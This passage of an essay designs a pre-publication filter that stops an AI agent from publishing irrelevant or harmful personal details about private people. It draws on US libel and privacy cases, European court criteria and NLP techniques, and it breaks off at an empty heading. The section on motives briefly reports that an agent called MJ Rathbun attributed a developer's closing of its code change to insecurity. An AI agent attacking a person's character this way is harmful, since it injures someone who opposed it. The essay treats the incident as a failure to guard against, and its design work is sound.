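People who suddenly attract attention often want to answer what others say about them, and courts have been reluctant to hold this against them. *Foretich v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (Judge Murnaghan, 1994) arose from a custody fight in which a mother made grave accusations against her child's paternal grandparents, whom no grand jury ever indicted. The dispute produced hundreds of articles and led Congress to limit how long judges in Washington, D.C. could jail someone for contempt in a custody case.

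The grandparents gave several interviews over a few years, attended at least three press conferences or rallies that their son or his supporters had organized, and appeared on at least two television shows. No evidence suggested that they had sought the interviews. Besides denying the accusations, they criticized the mother, described the home they had provided for the child, and talked about their own distress. Murnaghan still held that they were private figures because they had spoken and acted "predominantly in self-defense".

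Under footnote 31 of *Waldbaum*, someone who answers reporters' questions or replies to comments about themselves is not necessarily trying to play a significant role in resolving the controversy. Elsewhere in the opinion, the D.C. Circuit also noted that correcting an inaccurate report doesn't by itself prove access to the media. If replying made someone a public figure, the target of a false accusation would have to leave it unanswered or give up some protection against the next one. An agent could also get around the rule in *Hutchinson* by attacking someone and waiting for them to respond.

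The filter therefore has to distinguish replies to accusations from arguments about the disputed question. If the traffic consultant says "I used the county's own traffic counts", he is answering the charge that he rigged the forecast. If he writes a newspaper column urging the council to grant the permit, he has joined the debate. Some remarks do both, such as "My forecast is sound, and this town needs the plant". Murnaghan's word "predominantly" suggests that the filter should judge such remarks together rather than change someone's status over one sentence.

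To judge whether a speaker has joined a debate, who contacted whom and whether the speaker asked the public or an official to do anything are better evidence than the number of media appearances. When this evidence is unclear, the filter should record the remark as a reply. This will sometimes filter out fair criticism of someone who had joined the debate, but a reviewer can correct that before publication.

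### Whether status fades

In 1958 a federal grand jury in New York was investigating Soviet spies. It had repeatedly summoned Ilya Wolston, whose aunt and uncle had pleaded guilty to espionage. On July 1 he failed to appear, apparently because of poor health. He later offered to testify, but the authorities refused. He pleaded guilty to contempt of court and received a suspended sentence. Newspapers in Washington and New York printed 15 stories mentioning these events within six weeks. The publicity then died down, and Wolston largely returned to private life. He was never indicted for espionage, but a 1974 Reader's Digest book listed him as a Soviet agent.

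Wolston sued, and the trial court held that he had become a public figure in 1958 and still was one for comment on his connection with espionage. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that Soviet espionage and his involvement in it were still a legitimate topic of debate and that the "mere lapse of time is not decisive". Before the Supreme Court ruled, a column in the New York Law Journal took this to mean that a person who had consented to become a public figure could not later revoke that consent.

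The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979), but on a different ground. Six justices held that Wolston had never been a public figure. The government had drawn him into the investigation against his will, he had never discussed it with the press, and he had done only what was necessary to defend himself. The justices also refused to treat everyone convicted of a crime as a public figure for comment on the conviction, which they thought would create an "open season" on such people. Wolston had dropped the argument that he had lost any public figure status through the passage of time, and in a footnote the justices left open whether or when that can happen.

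Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Marshall, would have decided the case on that point. He thought the 16 years between the contempt case and the book had ended any public status Wolston had. Both reasons in *Gertz* had weakened over that time. Wolston might have been able to get a denial into the newspapers in 1958, but hardly in 1974. Whatever risk he had accepted by ignoring the grand jury, he had since deliberately tried to regain his anonymity.

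Blackmun accepted that someone could be a public figure for news reports about an event but not for a later history of it. He did not think this was unfair to historians, because they have time to check their sources, while a reporter on a deadline may not. This reasoning applies even more strongly to an agent, whose only deadline is the one its operator sets.

Justice Brennan, the only dissenter on Wolston's status, adopted the appeals court's reasoning. That reasoning explains why people may still want to discuss espionage, but not why Wolston should still count as a participant, since a controversy can continue long after one person's part in it has ended. The majority even doubted that there was much debate about Soviet espionage in 1958, because no responsible citizen favored it.

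However, Brennan's side has good reason to worry that if Quinn's status simply ended, an agent writing in 2042 could not explain who had led the campaign. The filter can avoid this by treating her past public acts differently from new claims about her. The agent could always report that she led the opposition in 2026 and what she argued at the time. Once her status had ended, it would need a human reviewer's approval to publish a new accusation about her conduct in the campaign.

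### Three ways to end it

A fixed expiry date is the simplest rule. The filter might treat Quinn as public until two years after the council votes on November 17, 2026. She would know when her status would end, but she would become private on that date even if she had started another campaign against the incinerator the week before.

Another approach is gradual decay. The filter gives Quinn a score based on her counted public acts, n, and halves it every h years. After t years the score is

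n × 2^(−t/h)

If Quinn counts as public while the score is above 1, her status lasts for h × log₂(n) years. With h set to one year, a person with two public acts stays public for one year and a person with 16 for four years. The longer period for prominent people seems reasonable, but once the last act is on file, the rule sets a different expiry date for each person. Quinn would also find her date hard to predict, because she would need to know which of her acts the filter had counted.

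Under the third approach, renewal by new participation, her status ends when the dispute is decided, and only a new act of hers in the same dispute restores it. Anniversary articles and other people's posts have no effect. *Holt v. Cox Enterprises* (1984), which Davis describes, comes close to this approach. A college football player had injured an opponent during a game in 1961, and newspapers discussed the incident for several years. It came up again in 1979 after he gave a sportswriter an interview, and a federal court in Georgia held that he was a limited-purpose public figure. Davis defended the result because the controversy was old and the player had voluntarily entered it. A filter that followed *Foretich* would first check whether he had used the interview to argue about the incident or only to defend himself.

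The table compares the rules, assuming that Quinn has 16 counted acts by the day of the vote and that h is one year.

| Date and event | Fixed two-year expiry | Gradual decay | Renewal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027: a newspaper looks back at the vote; Quinn is silent | Public | Public | Private |
| June 2029: the company applies again; Quinn is silent | Private | Public | Private |
| July 2029: Quinn starts a new petition | Private | Public | Public |
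| November 2042: a newspaper marks the anniversary | Private | Private | Private |

The fixed date fails in July 2029, when Quinn is campaigning again. Decay gives a doubtful answer in June 2029, because she may have lost interest in the incinerator or moved away. Renewal is too strict in January 2027, two months after the vote, when people still have good reason to argue about how she ran the campaign.

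Renewal with a short grace period avoids all three problems. Quinn would remain public for perhaps a year after the vote or her last act in the dispute, whichever came later, and any new act would start another year. The controversy record can store both dates. If she left the campaign early and actually stopped taking part, the year should run from her departure, since she would no longer influence the vote. The length of the period is a guess. The only number in *Wolston* comes from Blackmun, who considered 16 years long enough for public status to end but did not suggest that a shorter time would be too short.

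## When a personal detail is relevant to the controversy

Even with an accurate controversy record and good evidence that Mara Quinn is a public figure on the incinerator, a filter still has to decide whether a particular detail about her belongs in the article. The third step of the *Waldbaum* test, germaneness, is relevant but doesn't settle this, because Judge Tamm wrote it to decide which false statements the law should treat leniently, and many of the details that a filter should keep out of print are true.

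### False statements and true private facts

Suppose an agent truthfully reports that Quinn once received treatment for depression. She can't win a libel suit over it, whether she is a public or private figure, because truth defeats a libel claim. Her status would matter only if the statement were false. The limited-purpose doctrine therefore doesn't determine whether an agent may reveal her medical history.

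A different claim, public disclosure of private facts, deals with true statements. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a summary of the law that many state courts follow, gives the usual definition. A publisher is liable for giving publicity to a matter of private life if doing so "would be highly offensive to a reasonable person" and the matter "is not of legitimate concern to the public". First Amendment Watch's *Privacy (Embarrassing Private Facts)* explains that truth is no defense because the complaint is that the fact was too intimate to reveal.

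Publicity means communication to the public at large. Telling one person or a small group doesn't count, so an agent's email to a single colleague would not qualify. Printing something in a newspaper counts even if few people buy the paper, and an agent's post on an open blog probably would too.

The table shows roughly what Quinn could sue over.

| Statement | Related to her part in the campaign | Unrelated to it |
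|---|---|---|
| False and damaging | She must prove actual malice | She must prove the fault her state requires of private people, such as negligence |
| True and already public | No claim | Usually no claim |
| True and private | Usually no claim | A claim, if the disclosure is highly offensive |

A filter should try to stop everything in the first row. Relevance matters for the other two rows. There, the filter has to be stricter than the law, which generally lets anyone repeat a true fact that is already public.

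The private-facts claim is also weaker in practice than its definition suggests. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out damages for publishing facts from court records that are open to the public. Two years later the American Law Institute warned that nobody had established whether the First Amendment allows damages for true statements at all. *Protecting Truthful Speech* (2013) argues for narrowing the claim much further, by requiring a plaintiff to show a substantial threat to someone's safety and never just a loss of privacy. On that view Quinn could sue over the publication of her home address but not of her depression.

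This is a serious argument about what courts may punish, but it is much weaker against a filter, because a developer who stops its own agent from publishing something doesn't fine or silence anyone else. The developer can use the law's questions about relevance in the filter and block irrelevant details even where courts would be reluctant to punish their publication.

Privacy law already ties protection to a topic, much as libel law does. *Gill v. Hearst Publishing* (1953) concerned a magazine photograph of a couple embracing at their ice cream stand. California's highest court said that a person loses protection only to the degree and "in whatever connection" their life has ceased to be private.

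### The logical connection test

In June 1990 a car carrying Ruth Shulman and three members of her family left a California highway and overturned. A rescue helicopter arrived with a medic, a nurse wearing a microphone, and a cameraman who worked for a television producer. Three months later a documentary series broadcast a nine-minute segment that included Shulman's voice as rescuers cut her free and flew her to the hospital. Nobody had asked her permission, and she sued over both the recording and the broadcast.

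Justice Werdegar noted in her lead opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.* (1998) that "newsworthy" can describe either what interests people or what ought to interest them. The first meaning would eliminate the privacy claim, since publishers seldom print what nobody wants to read, while the second would have judges making editorial decisions. Werdegar sought a middle course in earlier decisions and found that courts had mostly looked for a logical connection between the event that brought a person to public attention and the particular fact disclosed. They protected the publisher if the fact was substantially relevant to the newsworthy subject.

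Shulman's lawyers conceded that road accidents and rescue services were matters of public interest. Werdegar also asked what Shulman's words and appearance contributed, because a newsworthy subject doesn't make everything about the people in it newsworthy. The segment was largely about the nurse, whose job included calming a patient in pain and confusion, and viewers could hardly understand that work without hearing the patient. The footage was therefore relevant, and Shulman lost her claim over the broadcast.

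Her lawyers had also argued that the public could have understood the rescue without it. Werdegar replied that the standard "is not necessity", since courts can't sit as "superior editors of the press". A publisher's filter can apply a necessity test, as an editor would, by checking whether the article needs the detail. If a paragraph about the permit makes the same point without Quinn's medical history, the filter should remove the history.

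Werdegar limited her own test so that even a relevant fact may lose protection if the intrusion is greatly disproportionate to its relevance, especially when the fact is intimate and the connection slight. She quoted the Restatement's example that a publisher may reveal things about a murderer or a president that it may not reveal about someone merely injured in a car accident. Quinn falls between these cases because she chose to lead a campaign but holds no power over the permit.

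Shulman could still pursue her separate claim for intrusion. The California Supreme Court held that a jury might find it wrongful to film inside the helicopter or to record her conversations with the nurse, however relevant the material was. An outbound filter checks only the draft, which may not show how the agent obtained a fact. The agent should therefore attach the source of each personal detail, so that the filter can send for review anything that came from a private message or an account the agent had no right to open.

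### What "motives" lets in

Tamm accepted four kinds of personal detail as germane, and three of them (talents, education and experience) are fairly easy to judge. If Quinn announces that she has recalculated the truck traffic, readers have a reason to know whether she has ever worked with traffic data.

Motives are much harder to judge, because an agent can turn almost any fact about a person into an explanation of why they act. If every such explanation counts as a motive, the germaneness test excludes almost nothing. An agent could write that Quinn took up the campaign because her marriage had failed and she needed something to do, or that depression makes her see threats where there are none. The MJ Rathbun agent did this to Scott Shambaugh when it attributed his closing of a code change to insecurity.

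In a footnote, Tamm cites an even broader authority, *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964). There the U.S. Supreme Court treated anything that might touch on an official's fitness for office as relevant, and it listed "improper motivation" among the best examples. But that passage is about officials. Citizens can't watch everything a mayor does, so they have to rely partly on the mayor's character. Quinn can't grant or refuse the permit, and she mostly offers arguments that other people can check. If her traffic count is right, her reasons for making it don't change that. Her motives matter mainly when readers have to take her word for something, such as how she did the count or whom she speaks for.

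A designer might allow a personal detail as evidence of motive only if it would lead a person to favor one side. A payment from a rival waste company would qualify because the rival gains if the council refuses the permit. Depression would not, because a person with depression is no more likely to oppose an incinerator than to support one. This test would exclude most amateur psychology but allow the fact that Quinn's son has asthma, which gives a parent a reason to worry about emissions.

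Another possible limit is to allow only documented details. A reviewer can check an interest shown by an invoice, a property deed or an employment contract, whereas calling someone "insecure" is a guess about their mind. This limit would have stopped the worst of the attack on Shambaugh, but it would not stop a well-documented diagnosis.

The filter can also check whether a milder fact would be nearly as informative. Readers who know that Quinn has a family in the town already understand that she might worry about the air they breathe, so her son's diagnosis adds little. But no milder fact would inform readers of a secret payment.

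| Fact about Quinn | Favors one side? | Documented? | Would a milder fact do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival waste company pays her, according to invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Relevant |
| Her house is close to the site | Yes | Yes | Yes, "she lives near the site" | Use the milder fact |
| Her son has asthma | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, "she has a family in the town" | Use the milder fact |
| She once received treatment for depression | No | Perhaps | Nothing to replace | Not relevant |
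| She is bitter and wants attention | No | No | Nothing to replace | Not relevant |

The three limits work only in combination, and they can exclude true explanations of why someone joined a campaign. Some people do join out of loneliness or spite, and a biographer with years of interviews might be able to show it. An agent that has searched the web for eight minutes can't, so little is lost when the filter stops it from trying.

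### Diaz and Sipple

Two California decisions, a year apart, show how much depends on the question in dispute and on who already knew the fact.

Toni Ann Diaz was the first woman elected student body president at the College of Alameda, a two-year college near Oakland. In March 1978 she accused its administrators of misusing student funds and said that somebody had stamped her signature on checks without authority. Confidential sources then told an Oakland Tribune columnist a detail of her medical history that she had shared only with her immediate family and closest friends. The columnist published it on March 26 with a joke at her expense. A jury awarded her $775,000, most of it in punitive damages against the newspaper.

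In *Diaz v. Oakland Tribune, Inc.* (1983), the California Court of Appeal reversed the award because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury. He had required the newspaper to prove that the item was newsworthy, when Diaz should have had to prove that it was not. He had also told the jurors that only a "compelling public need" could justify limiting her privacy. But Justice Barry-Deal rejected the newspaper's argument that it should have won outright. Diaz was "a public figure for some purposes", but Barry-Deal found little if any connection between the disclosed fact and Diaz's fitness for office. The fact had no bearing on Diaz's honesty or judgment, which readers needed to assess when deciding whether to believe her about the money.

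The newspaper had offered a broader subject, the changing role of women in society, to which the fact might have been relevant. Barry-Deal answered that the column had not tried to discuss that subject. The column was addressed to students at the college, and its joke removed any pretense that the writer meant to educate anyone. In effect, the judge refused to let the newspaper decide after publication which controversy the column was about.

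Oliver Sipple was in a San Francisco crowd on September 22, 1975, when a woman aimed a gun at President Ford. Sipple grabbed or struck her arm and may have saved the President's life. Two days later a San Francisco Chronicle columnist hinted at Sipple's sexual orientation, and newspapers around the country repeated it. His parents and siblings had not known. He sued, and the judge dismissed the case without a trial.

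In *Sipple v. Chronicle Publishing Co* (1984), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of Sipple's suit for two independent reasons. First, the fact that he was gay was not private. Hundreds of people in at least six cities knew it, magazines for the gay community had mentioned him by name, and he testified that he would have answered frankly if anyone had asked. Second, the articles had a political purpose. They contradicted a stereotype of gay men as timid and raised the question of whether the President had been slow to thank Sipple because of prejudice.

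If the controversy in Sipple's case had been only the attempt on the President's life, Sipple's private life would have been irrelevant, just as Diaz's medical history was irrelevant to student funds. The broader political questions made it relevant, and the judges accepted those questions because the articles discussed them.

A filter following the rules for independent sources would probably reach the opposite result. The opinion cites no report of a possible presidential snub of Sipple that predates the Chronicle's column, and readers could hardly have suspected prejudice until a newspaper disclosed his sexual orientation. The disclosure therefore helped create the question that justified it. The stereotype was an older subject, but nothing in the opinion shows that Sipple had taken a leading part in public argument about it. He had a role in stopping a shooting, and his orientation was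 irrelevant to that topic.

The finding on prior publicity is also a poor guide for a filter. Sipple had been open among people who shared his community, but the newspapers told his family and the rest of the country. Justice Carter had objected to this kind of reasoning in his dissent in the ice cream stand case, writing that being seen by a tiny fraction of the public isn't consent to being seen by millions of magazine readers. His point is stronger now that an agent can find a name in an obscure magazine in seconds. A filter should treat a personal fact as public only if the person has offered it to an audience similar to the one the agent is writing for. If Quinn mentioned her depression on a support forum under her own name, the filter should not treat it as public for a wider audience.

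Diaz's case also shows that a fact can be private even when parts of it are in official files. The Tribune's city editor had confirmed the tip in police records, but those records were under a former name, and the newspaper could connect them with Diaz, the student president, only through its confidential sources. Agents that build profiles routinely make such connections. The filter should judge the fact that results from combining the records, since a reader could not have learned anything about Diaz from any one of them alone.

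The California Court of Appeal went further and said that a fact from an old public record could become private again, but that part of the opinion is no longer safe to rely on. The California Supreme Court's *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004) held that documentary producers were not liable for taking information from court records about a man who had served a prison term many years earlier and had since lived an obscure, lawful life. According to RCFP, the ruling overturned the 1971 decision behind the older view. An agent could therefore lawfully publish Quinn's 20-year-old conviction if it found the file in a courthouse, so the filter needs its own rule based on relevance. An old fraud conviction may matter if she is collecting donations for the campaign, but an old drunk driving conviction does not.

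The contrast between the two decisions is weaker than it seems. The court in Diaz's case held only that a properly instructed jury could decide for her, while the court in Sipple's held that no jury could decide for him. Both courts also gave weight to why the journalists had published. That is a bad test for an agent, because a language model can add a sentence about a serious social question to any disclosure and easily leave out a joke like the one that hurt the Tribune's case.

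### Why a similar subject is not enough

A program can judge relevance most easily by measuring how similar a statement's topic is to the controversy's, but this method overrates some irrelevant details and misses some relevant ones. "Quinn's son has asthma" shares vocabulary with discussions of emissions, yet it reveals a child's health and adds almost nothing to the argument over the permit. "Northfield Holdings transferred $4,000 to Quinn in April" doesn't mention waste, air or traffic, but it may be the most relevant sentence in the draft if Northfield (an invented company) owns a rival waste firm.

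A fact is relevant when it gives a reasonable reader some reason to change their answer to the disputed question or their trust in a participant's claims about it. Neither the boy's asthma nor the transfer affects the accuracy of the emissions forecast, but the transfer does affect how much a reader should rely on Quinn's account of evidence that only she has seen.

Courts have also had to distinguish a newsworthy subject from the personal details published about it. In one Illinois decision that Werdegar discusses, a newspaper had printed a mother's private words to her murdered son as his body lay in a hospital room. Nobody disputed that gang violence was a proper subject, and the words were about one of its victims, but the court held that they were not newsworthy. In other cases, the medical subject was legitimate but the patient's identity added nothing. A Missouri court protected a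 woman whose name and photograph appeared in an article about her unusual illness, and a court in Washington, D.C. protected a patient whose photograph illustrated talks on cosmetic surgery.

These cases suggest replacing the person with a general description to check whether the argument still works. "Children with asthma live near the site" makes the point about emissions at least as well as a sentence about Quinn's son, and it identifies nobody. But "A rival company is paying somebody in the town" loses nearly all its value without Quinn's name. The check can give the wrong answer for a narrative. Werdegar thought that the rescue broadcast could not have hidden Shulman's identity completely without badly weakening the story. That reason for identifying someone will rarely apply to an agent writing about a permit.

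Quinn might raise her son's asthma herself at a public meeting. She can make her own health part of the dispute, but it is much less clear that she can do the same with his. American law is not especially protective here. In 1969 the California Supreme Court allowed a newspaper to report the juvenile offenses of a city council candidate's children, because voters might connect them with her qualifications. The filter can be more cautious and let the agent report only that Quinn cited her family's health. Readers then learn her reason without the boy's diagnosis appearing in searches for his mother's name.

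### Wikipedia and the European Court of Human Rights

Wikipedia's editors face a similar problem with people known for only one thing. Under their policy on biographies of living people, editors should use restraint with relatively unknown people and include only material relevant to their notability, meaning the reason they have an article. Editors should also presume in favor of privacy for relatives who are not notable themselves.

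Wikipedia's rule is simpler than the American case law and closer to what a filter needs. Quinn would be notable for opposing an incinerator, so her petition belongs in the article and her son's exam results don't. The rule applies even to true and well-sourced facts, and editors don't have to decide whether a disclosure is highly offensive. Its weakness is that "notability" can be interpreted as broadly as "local politics". If an editor describes Quinn as a teacher turned campaigner, the parent's complaint about her grading can count as relevant. Wikipedia's volunteers can argue about such a description for weeks and correct the page, but a filter has to decide once, before publication. Comparing the detail with the written question in the controversy record is safer.

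The European Court of Human Rights set out criteria for balancing respect for private life and freedom of expression, two rights of equal rank, in *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* and *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)*, both decided on February 7, 2012. Judges consider whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is and what the report is about, how the person has behaved towards the press, and the content, form and consequences of the publication. They also consider how the publisher obtained the material and whether a written report is true. If a national court has punished the publisher, they consider how severe the penalty was.

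In *Axel Springer*, a German newspaper reported the arrest of a television actor who played a police superintendent. The European court held that Germany had violated the publisher's freedom of expression by restraining the reports. The actor was well known, he had talked about his private life in interviews, and a prosecutor had confirmed the arrest. *Von Hannover* concerned a photograph of Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband on a skiing holiday. The German courts allowed the photograph because the accompanying article discussed the illness of her father, the reigning prince, and how his family behaved during it. The European court accepted that reasoning.

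Considering the consequences for the person is a useful addition, since neither the *Waldbaum* test nor a bare test of logical connection requires it. The court has also said that people don't lose all protection by having cooperated with the press earlier. Quinn could give a newspaper one interview about her family without opening the subject to every agent that finds the interview.

But the criteria have no fixed order or weights, so two careful reviewers could apply all of them to the same sentence and disagree. There is also a loophole. In *Von Hannover*, a holiday photograph was acceptable largely because of the article printed beside it, and an agent can write a serious article to accompany any detail. The filter should require the detail itself to contribute to the debate.

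### Questions for a single statement

The filter can combine these standards into an ordered series of checks on one statement. It runs the checks after it has chosen the controversy record and confirmed that the person has a current part in the dispute, and it stops when one of them settles the matter.

1. Does the statement contain a detail that stays blocked on every topic? These are home addresses, personal phone numbers and email addresses, account and identity numbers, daily movements, and the names or identifying details of relatives who have no part in the dispute. The filter removes the detail and continues with whatever is left.
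2. Does a source that a reviewer can open support the statement? If not, the filter blocks it, or refers it to a human if readers would need to know it were it true.
3. Does it describe something the person publicly said or did in the dispute? If so, it passes.
4. Can the filter complete the sentence "This matters to the question because..." with a reason that would affect a reasonable reader's answer or trust? If not, it blocks the statement.
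5. If that reason concerns a motive, is the interest documented, and does it favor one side? If not, the filter blocks the statement.
6. Would a less personal fact serve nearly as well? If so, the filter substitutes it.
7. Is the remaining fact private, or likely to do serious harm? If so, the filter refers it to a human, who weighs the harm against what readers would learn. Otherwise it passes.

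The table gives one statement about Quinn for each question.

| Statement in the draft | Question that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday's march will start from her house, followed by the address | 1 | Keep the day, remove the address |
| A rival waste company is paying her, according to an anonymous post | 2 | Refer |
| Her leaflet gave the wrong figure for emissions | 3 | Pass |
| A parent complained about how she graded an essay | 4 | Block |
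| She has separated from her husband and is taking her anger out on the council | 5 | Block |
| The incinerator would cut the value of her house, with a figure from a property site | 6 | Say that she owns a home near the site |
| Invoices show that a rival waste company paid her $4,000 | 7 | Refer |

The fourth question is the easiest to abuse, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for nearly anything. Writing the reason down at least lets a reviewer reject it. It also helps to test the reason against the opposite position. If a fact about Quinn's marriage could explain her support for the plan as plausibly as it explains her opposition, the reason doesn't show that the fact is relevant.

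The filter checks the fixed list before considering relevance so that it always blocks addresses, even if someone argues that Quinn's is relevant because it shows how close Quinn lives to the site.

Relatives are the most difficult entry on the list. If Quinn's brother runs the rival waste company, readers should know about the connection, and the company's website may already name him as its director. He might be a participant in the dispute in his own right, with a separate entry in the controversy record. Until a reviewer decides whether he is, the agent can write that a close relative of Quinn's runs a competing firm.

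## Detecting drift from the controversy to unrelated personal details

The relevance checks judge one statement about one person, but an agent gives the filter a whole article. The article may open with Mara Quinn's objection to the incinerator permit and end with details about her family, even though each sentence leads naturally to the next. Drift is this movement from the controversy to personal details that are not germane to it. To find most drift, the filter has to split the article into statements and check each one. It then has to check the article as a whole, because harmless sentences can together reveal or suggest something that none of them states.

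### The procedure

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
for statement in split(draft):
    remove_fixed_details(statement)            # addresses, phone numbers
    for person in identify_people(statement):
        record = match(person, draft, records)
        if uncertain(person):                  refer
        elif record is None:                   apply the rule for disputes without a record
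        elif not has_role(person, record):     cut
        else:                                  judge_relevance(statement, person, record)

check_together(edited_draft, earlier_posts)
```

Here "cut" means removing the statement, or only the words that identify the person if the rest is useful. The relevance step can pass, edit, block or refer a statement. If a statement is about two people, the filter applies the stricter result. The code leaves out heads of state and other all-purpose public figures, for whom a label is enough.

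The splitting step should produce sentences that each make sense on their own. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) traces this idea to 2017 work on splitting complex sentences into shorter ones. In 2021 researchers added the requirement that each sentence be understandable without the surrounding text. Shortening a sentence can change what it asserts. For example, a program might extract "a rival waste company had paid her" from "Quinn denied that a rival waste company had paid her". MinIE, an earlier system, guarded against this by storing a claim's negation, certainty and source as separate notes.

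*TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking method, lists the kinds of wording that make a sentence depend on its context: pronouns, phrases such as "the decision", relative times and places such as "next year", and comparisons such as "another". Before the filter can classify "The teacher moved there last year", it has to replace "the teacher" with Quinn's name, "there" with a place and "last year" with a date.

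Programs that connect names with people usually follow the three stages described in the survey *Entity Linking Meets Deep Learning* (2021). A program lists everyone in a database whom the name might mean, ranks them using the surrounding text, and then decides whether any of them is right. If none is, it labels the name NIL. Most private people, such as Quinn's brother, will get this label because they have no encyclopedia entry. The filter should then assume that the name belongs to an unknown private person, and never match it to a better-known person who shares it. It also has to recognize descriptions, because "the woman who started the petition" identifies Quinn to anyone in town.

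The filter is most likely to match statements to records incorrectly if it compares only their wording, because a relevant statement may share no vocabulary with the dispute. A safer method is to select records by the draft's general subject, keep those that list the person, and test the statement against each one. Generous matching does little harm because statements still have to pass the relevance checks, which some good statements never reach if matching is strict.

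### Five sentences about Mara Quinn

Suppose an agent submits this paragraph:

1. Mara Quinn told the council on March 5 that the incinerator's traffic forecast was too low.
2. Before she became a teacher, she worked for three years as a statistician.
3. Her first marriage ended in divorce in 2014.
4. She now lives on Alder Lane, where the incinerator's trucks would pass.
5. Her brother has a conviction for dumping construction waste beside a county road.

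The cheapest way to look for drift is to turn each sentence and the question in the controversy record into embeddings and measure how close they are. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b it is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The scores in this table are invented, but a real program could easily produce the same order.

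| Sentence | Similarity to the permit question | What the full procedure finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objection | 0.78 | Something she did publicly in the dispute | Pass |
| 2. Statistician | 0.14 | Helps readers judge her criticism of a forecast | Pass |
| 3. Divorce | 0.08 | No effect on the permit question or on trust in her claims | Cut |
| 4. Street | 0.57 | Part of a home address; a milder fact would do | Change to "She lives near the truck route" |
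| 5. Brother | 0.49 | He has no part in the dispute | Cut |

Sentence 5, about the brother, scores high on similarity because his offense involved waste and a road, and the article is about an incinerator and its trucks. But his offense has no bearing on whether the council should grant the permit or whether Quinn's figures are right. Sentence 2, about her work as a statistician, is relevant but scores much lower, so no similarity threshold can pass it and still stop sentence 5.

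A single score for the whole paragraph would be worse than a score for each sentence. The five scores average 0.41, so a filter that accepted anything above 0.3 would pass all five sentences, including the one with the street name.

The same problem appears in research on chatbots. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that has just booked a customer's flight to Miami. If the customer then asks for a good book to read, the change of subject is obvious. A question about the best beaches near Miami also has nothing to do with booking flights, but "Miami" connects the two subjects. Drift in an article about a person nearly always has such a connection, because every sentence is about the same person.

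### Segments and aspects

A filter could instead look for the point where an article changes subject. Topic segmentation divides a text into consecutive parts, each about one topic. Older programs compare neighboring sentences and place a boundary where their similarity is lowest. In *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026) numbered the gaps between sentences and had a language model, GPT-3.5, return the numbers where a new segment began. They scored each program from 0 to 1 by how closely its boundaries matched the correct ones, with partial credit for near misses.

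On ten articles that the researchers had divided by hand, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38, better than two embedding-based programs, which scored 0.18 and 0.20. The embedding programs did better on artificial texts made by joining passages from unrelated Wikipedia articles, scoring about 0.45 to GPT-3.5's 0.29. Embeddings apparently work better when the subject changes abruptly than when a writer moves gradually from one subject to another, as someone profiling Quinn would. Ten articles is a tiny sample, and the researchers queried GPT-3.5 in August 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

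A more basic problem is that segmentation can miss a single off-topic sentence. Mackenzie and colleagues joined any segment shorter than 50 words to its neighbor, which is sensible for creating a table of contents. But the sentence about Quinn's divorce has only eight words, so it would be merged into a segment about her campaign. The usual scores don't penalize this much. *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents* (2026) explains that one of them, P_k, takes pairs of sentences a fixed distance apart and counts how often a program wrongly places them in the same segment or in different ones. A program can do well on that measure while missing the one sentence that matters. Segmentation may still be useful for finding long digressions, such as four paragraphs about Quinn's childhood.

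Entity-aspect linking comes closer to the idea of a person-topic pair. Ordinary entity linking can establish that "Clinton" means Hillary Clinton, but not whether a sentence concerns her time as a senator or her 2016 presidential campaign. *Entity-Aspect Linking* (Nanni, Ponzetto and Dietz, 2018) describes a program built to make this distinction. The program treats each main section of a person's or thing's Wikipedia page as one aspect, and compares the words and names around a mention with each section's heading and text. It then ranks the sections, using weights it has learned for each comparison.

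Nanni and colleagues tested a program that ranks the sections of a Wikipedia article by how well they match a mention of its subject. They used 201 links that Wikipedia's editors had made to particular sections. Each link had about six candidate sections, and choosing at random would have been right 16% of the time. The program ranked the correct section first in 70% of cases when it used only the sentence containing the mention, 65% when it used the paragraph and 57% when it used the whole section. More context made it less accurate because a text often mentions someone in passing. In one example, a sentence about Barack Obama traveling to Denmark to support Chicago's Olympic bid concerns his presidency, but the surrounding text keeps mentioning Chicago, which points to his earlier life there. Nanni and colleagues recommend using only the one to three most relevant sentences around a mention.

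This is a good argument for judging each statement separately, since seven paragraphs about an incinerator are poor evidence of what the eighth reveals about Quinn. Single-word embeddings also did worse than word counts that give rare words more weight (54% against 62%), although embeddings have improved greatly since 2018.

Ramsdell and Dietz (2020), in *A Large Test Collection for Entity Aspect Linking*, later used links between Wikipedia pages to build a published collection of a million examples. According to *Entity Aspect Link collection of Wikipedia Paragraphs (EAL v0.9)*, a program trained on part of that collection also ranked the right aspect first in 70% of validation cases, though on different examples. Chatterjee and Dietz, in *Predicting Guiding Entities for Entity Aspect Linking*, report a method that beats several earlier ones.

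Even a perfect aspect linker would be a problem for the filter, because it normally has to choose one of the aspects on its list. In the version that *AspectMMKG* (2023) describes, the linker picks the aspect with the highest probability, however low that probability is. When Nanni and colleagues applied their program to 750 posts about Brexit, human readers found that half were either too general for any aspect or not about the referendum, and the researchers removed these before scoring. A filter can't remove them, because it is looking for sentences that fit no part of the dispute, so it needs a linker that can answer "none of these".

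The other problem is that an aspect label doesn't show whether a detail is relevant to the controversy. A linker would probably put the brother's conviction under "family", which is an improvement on similarity. But it would put Quinn's years as a statistician under "career" and the asthma she described at a public meeting under "health", and a filter that kept only "campaign" would lose both.

### Models that judge a statement against instructions

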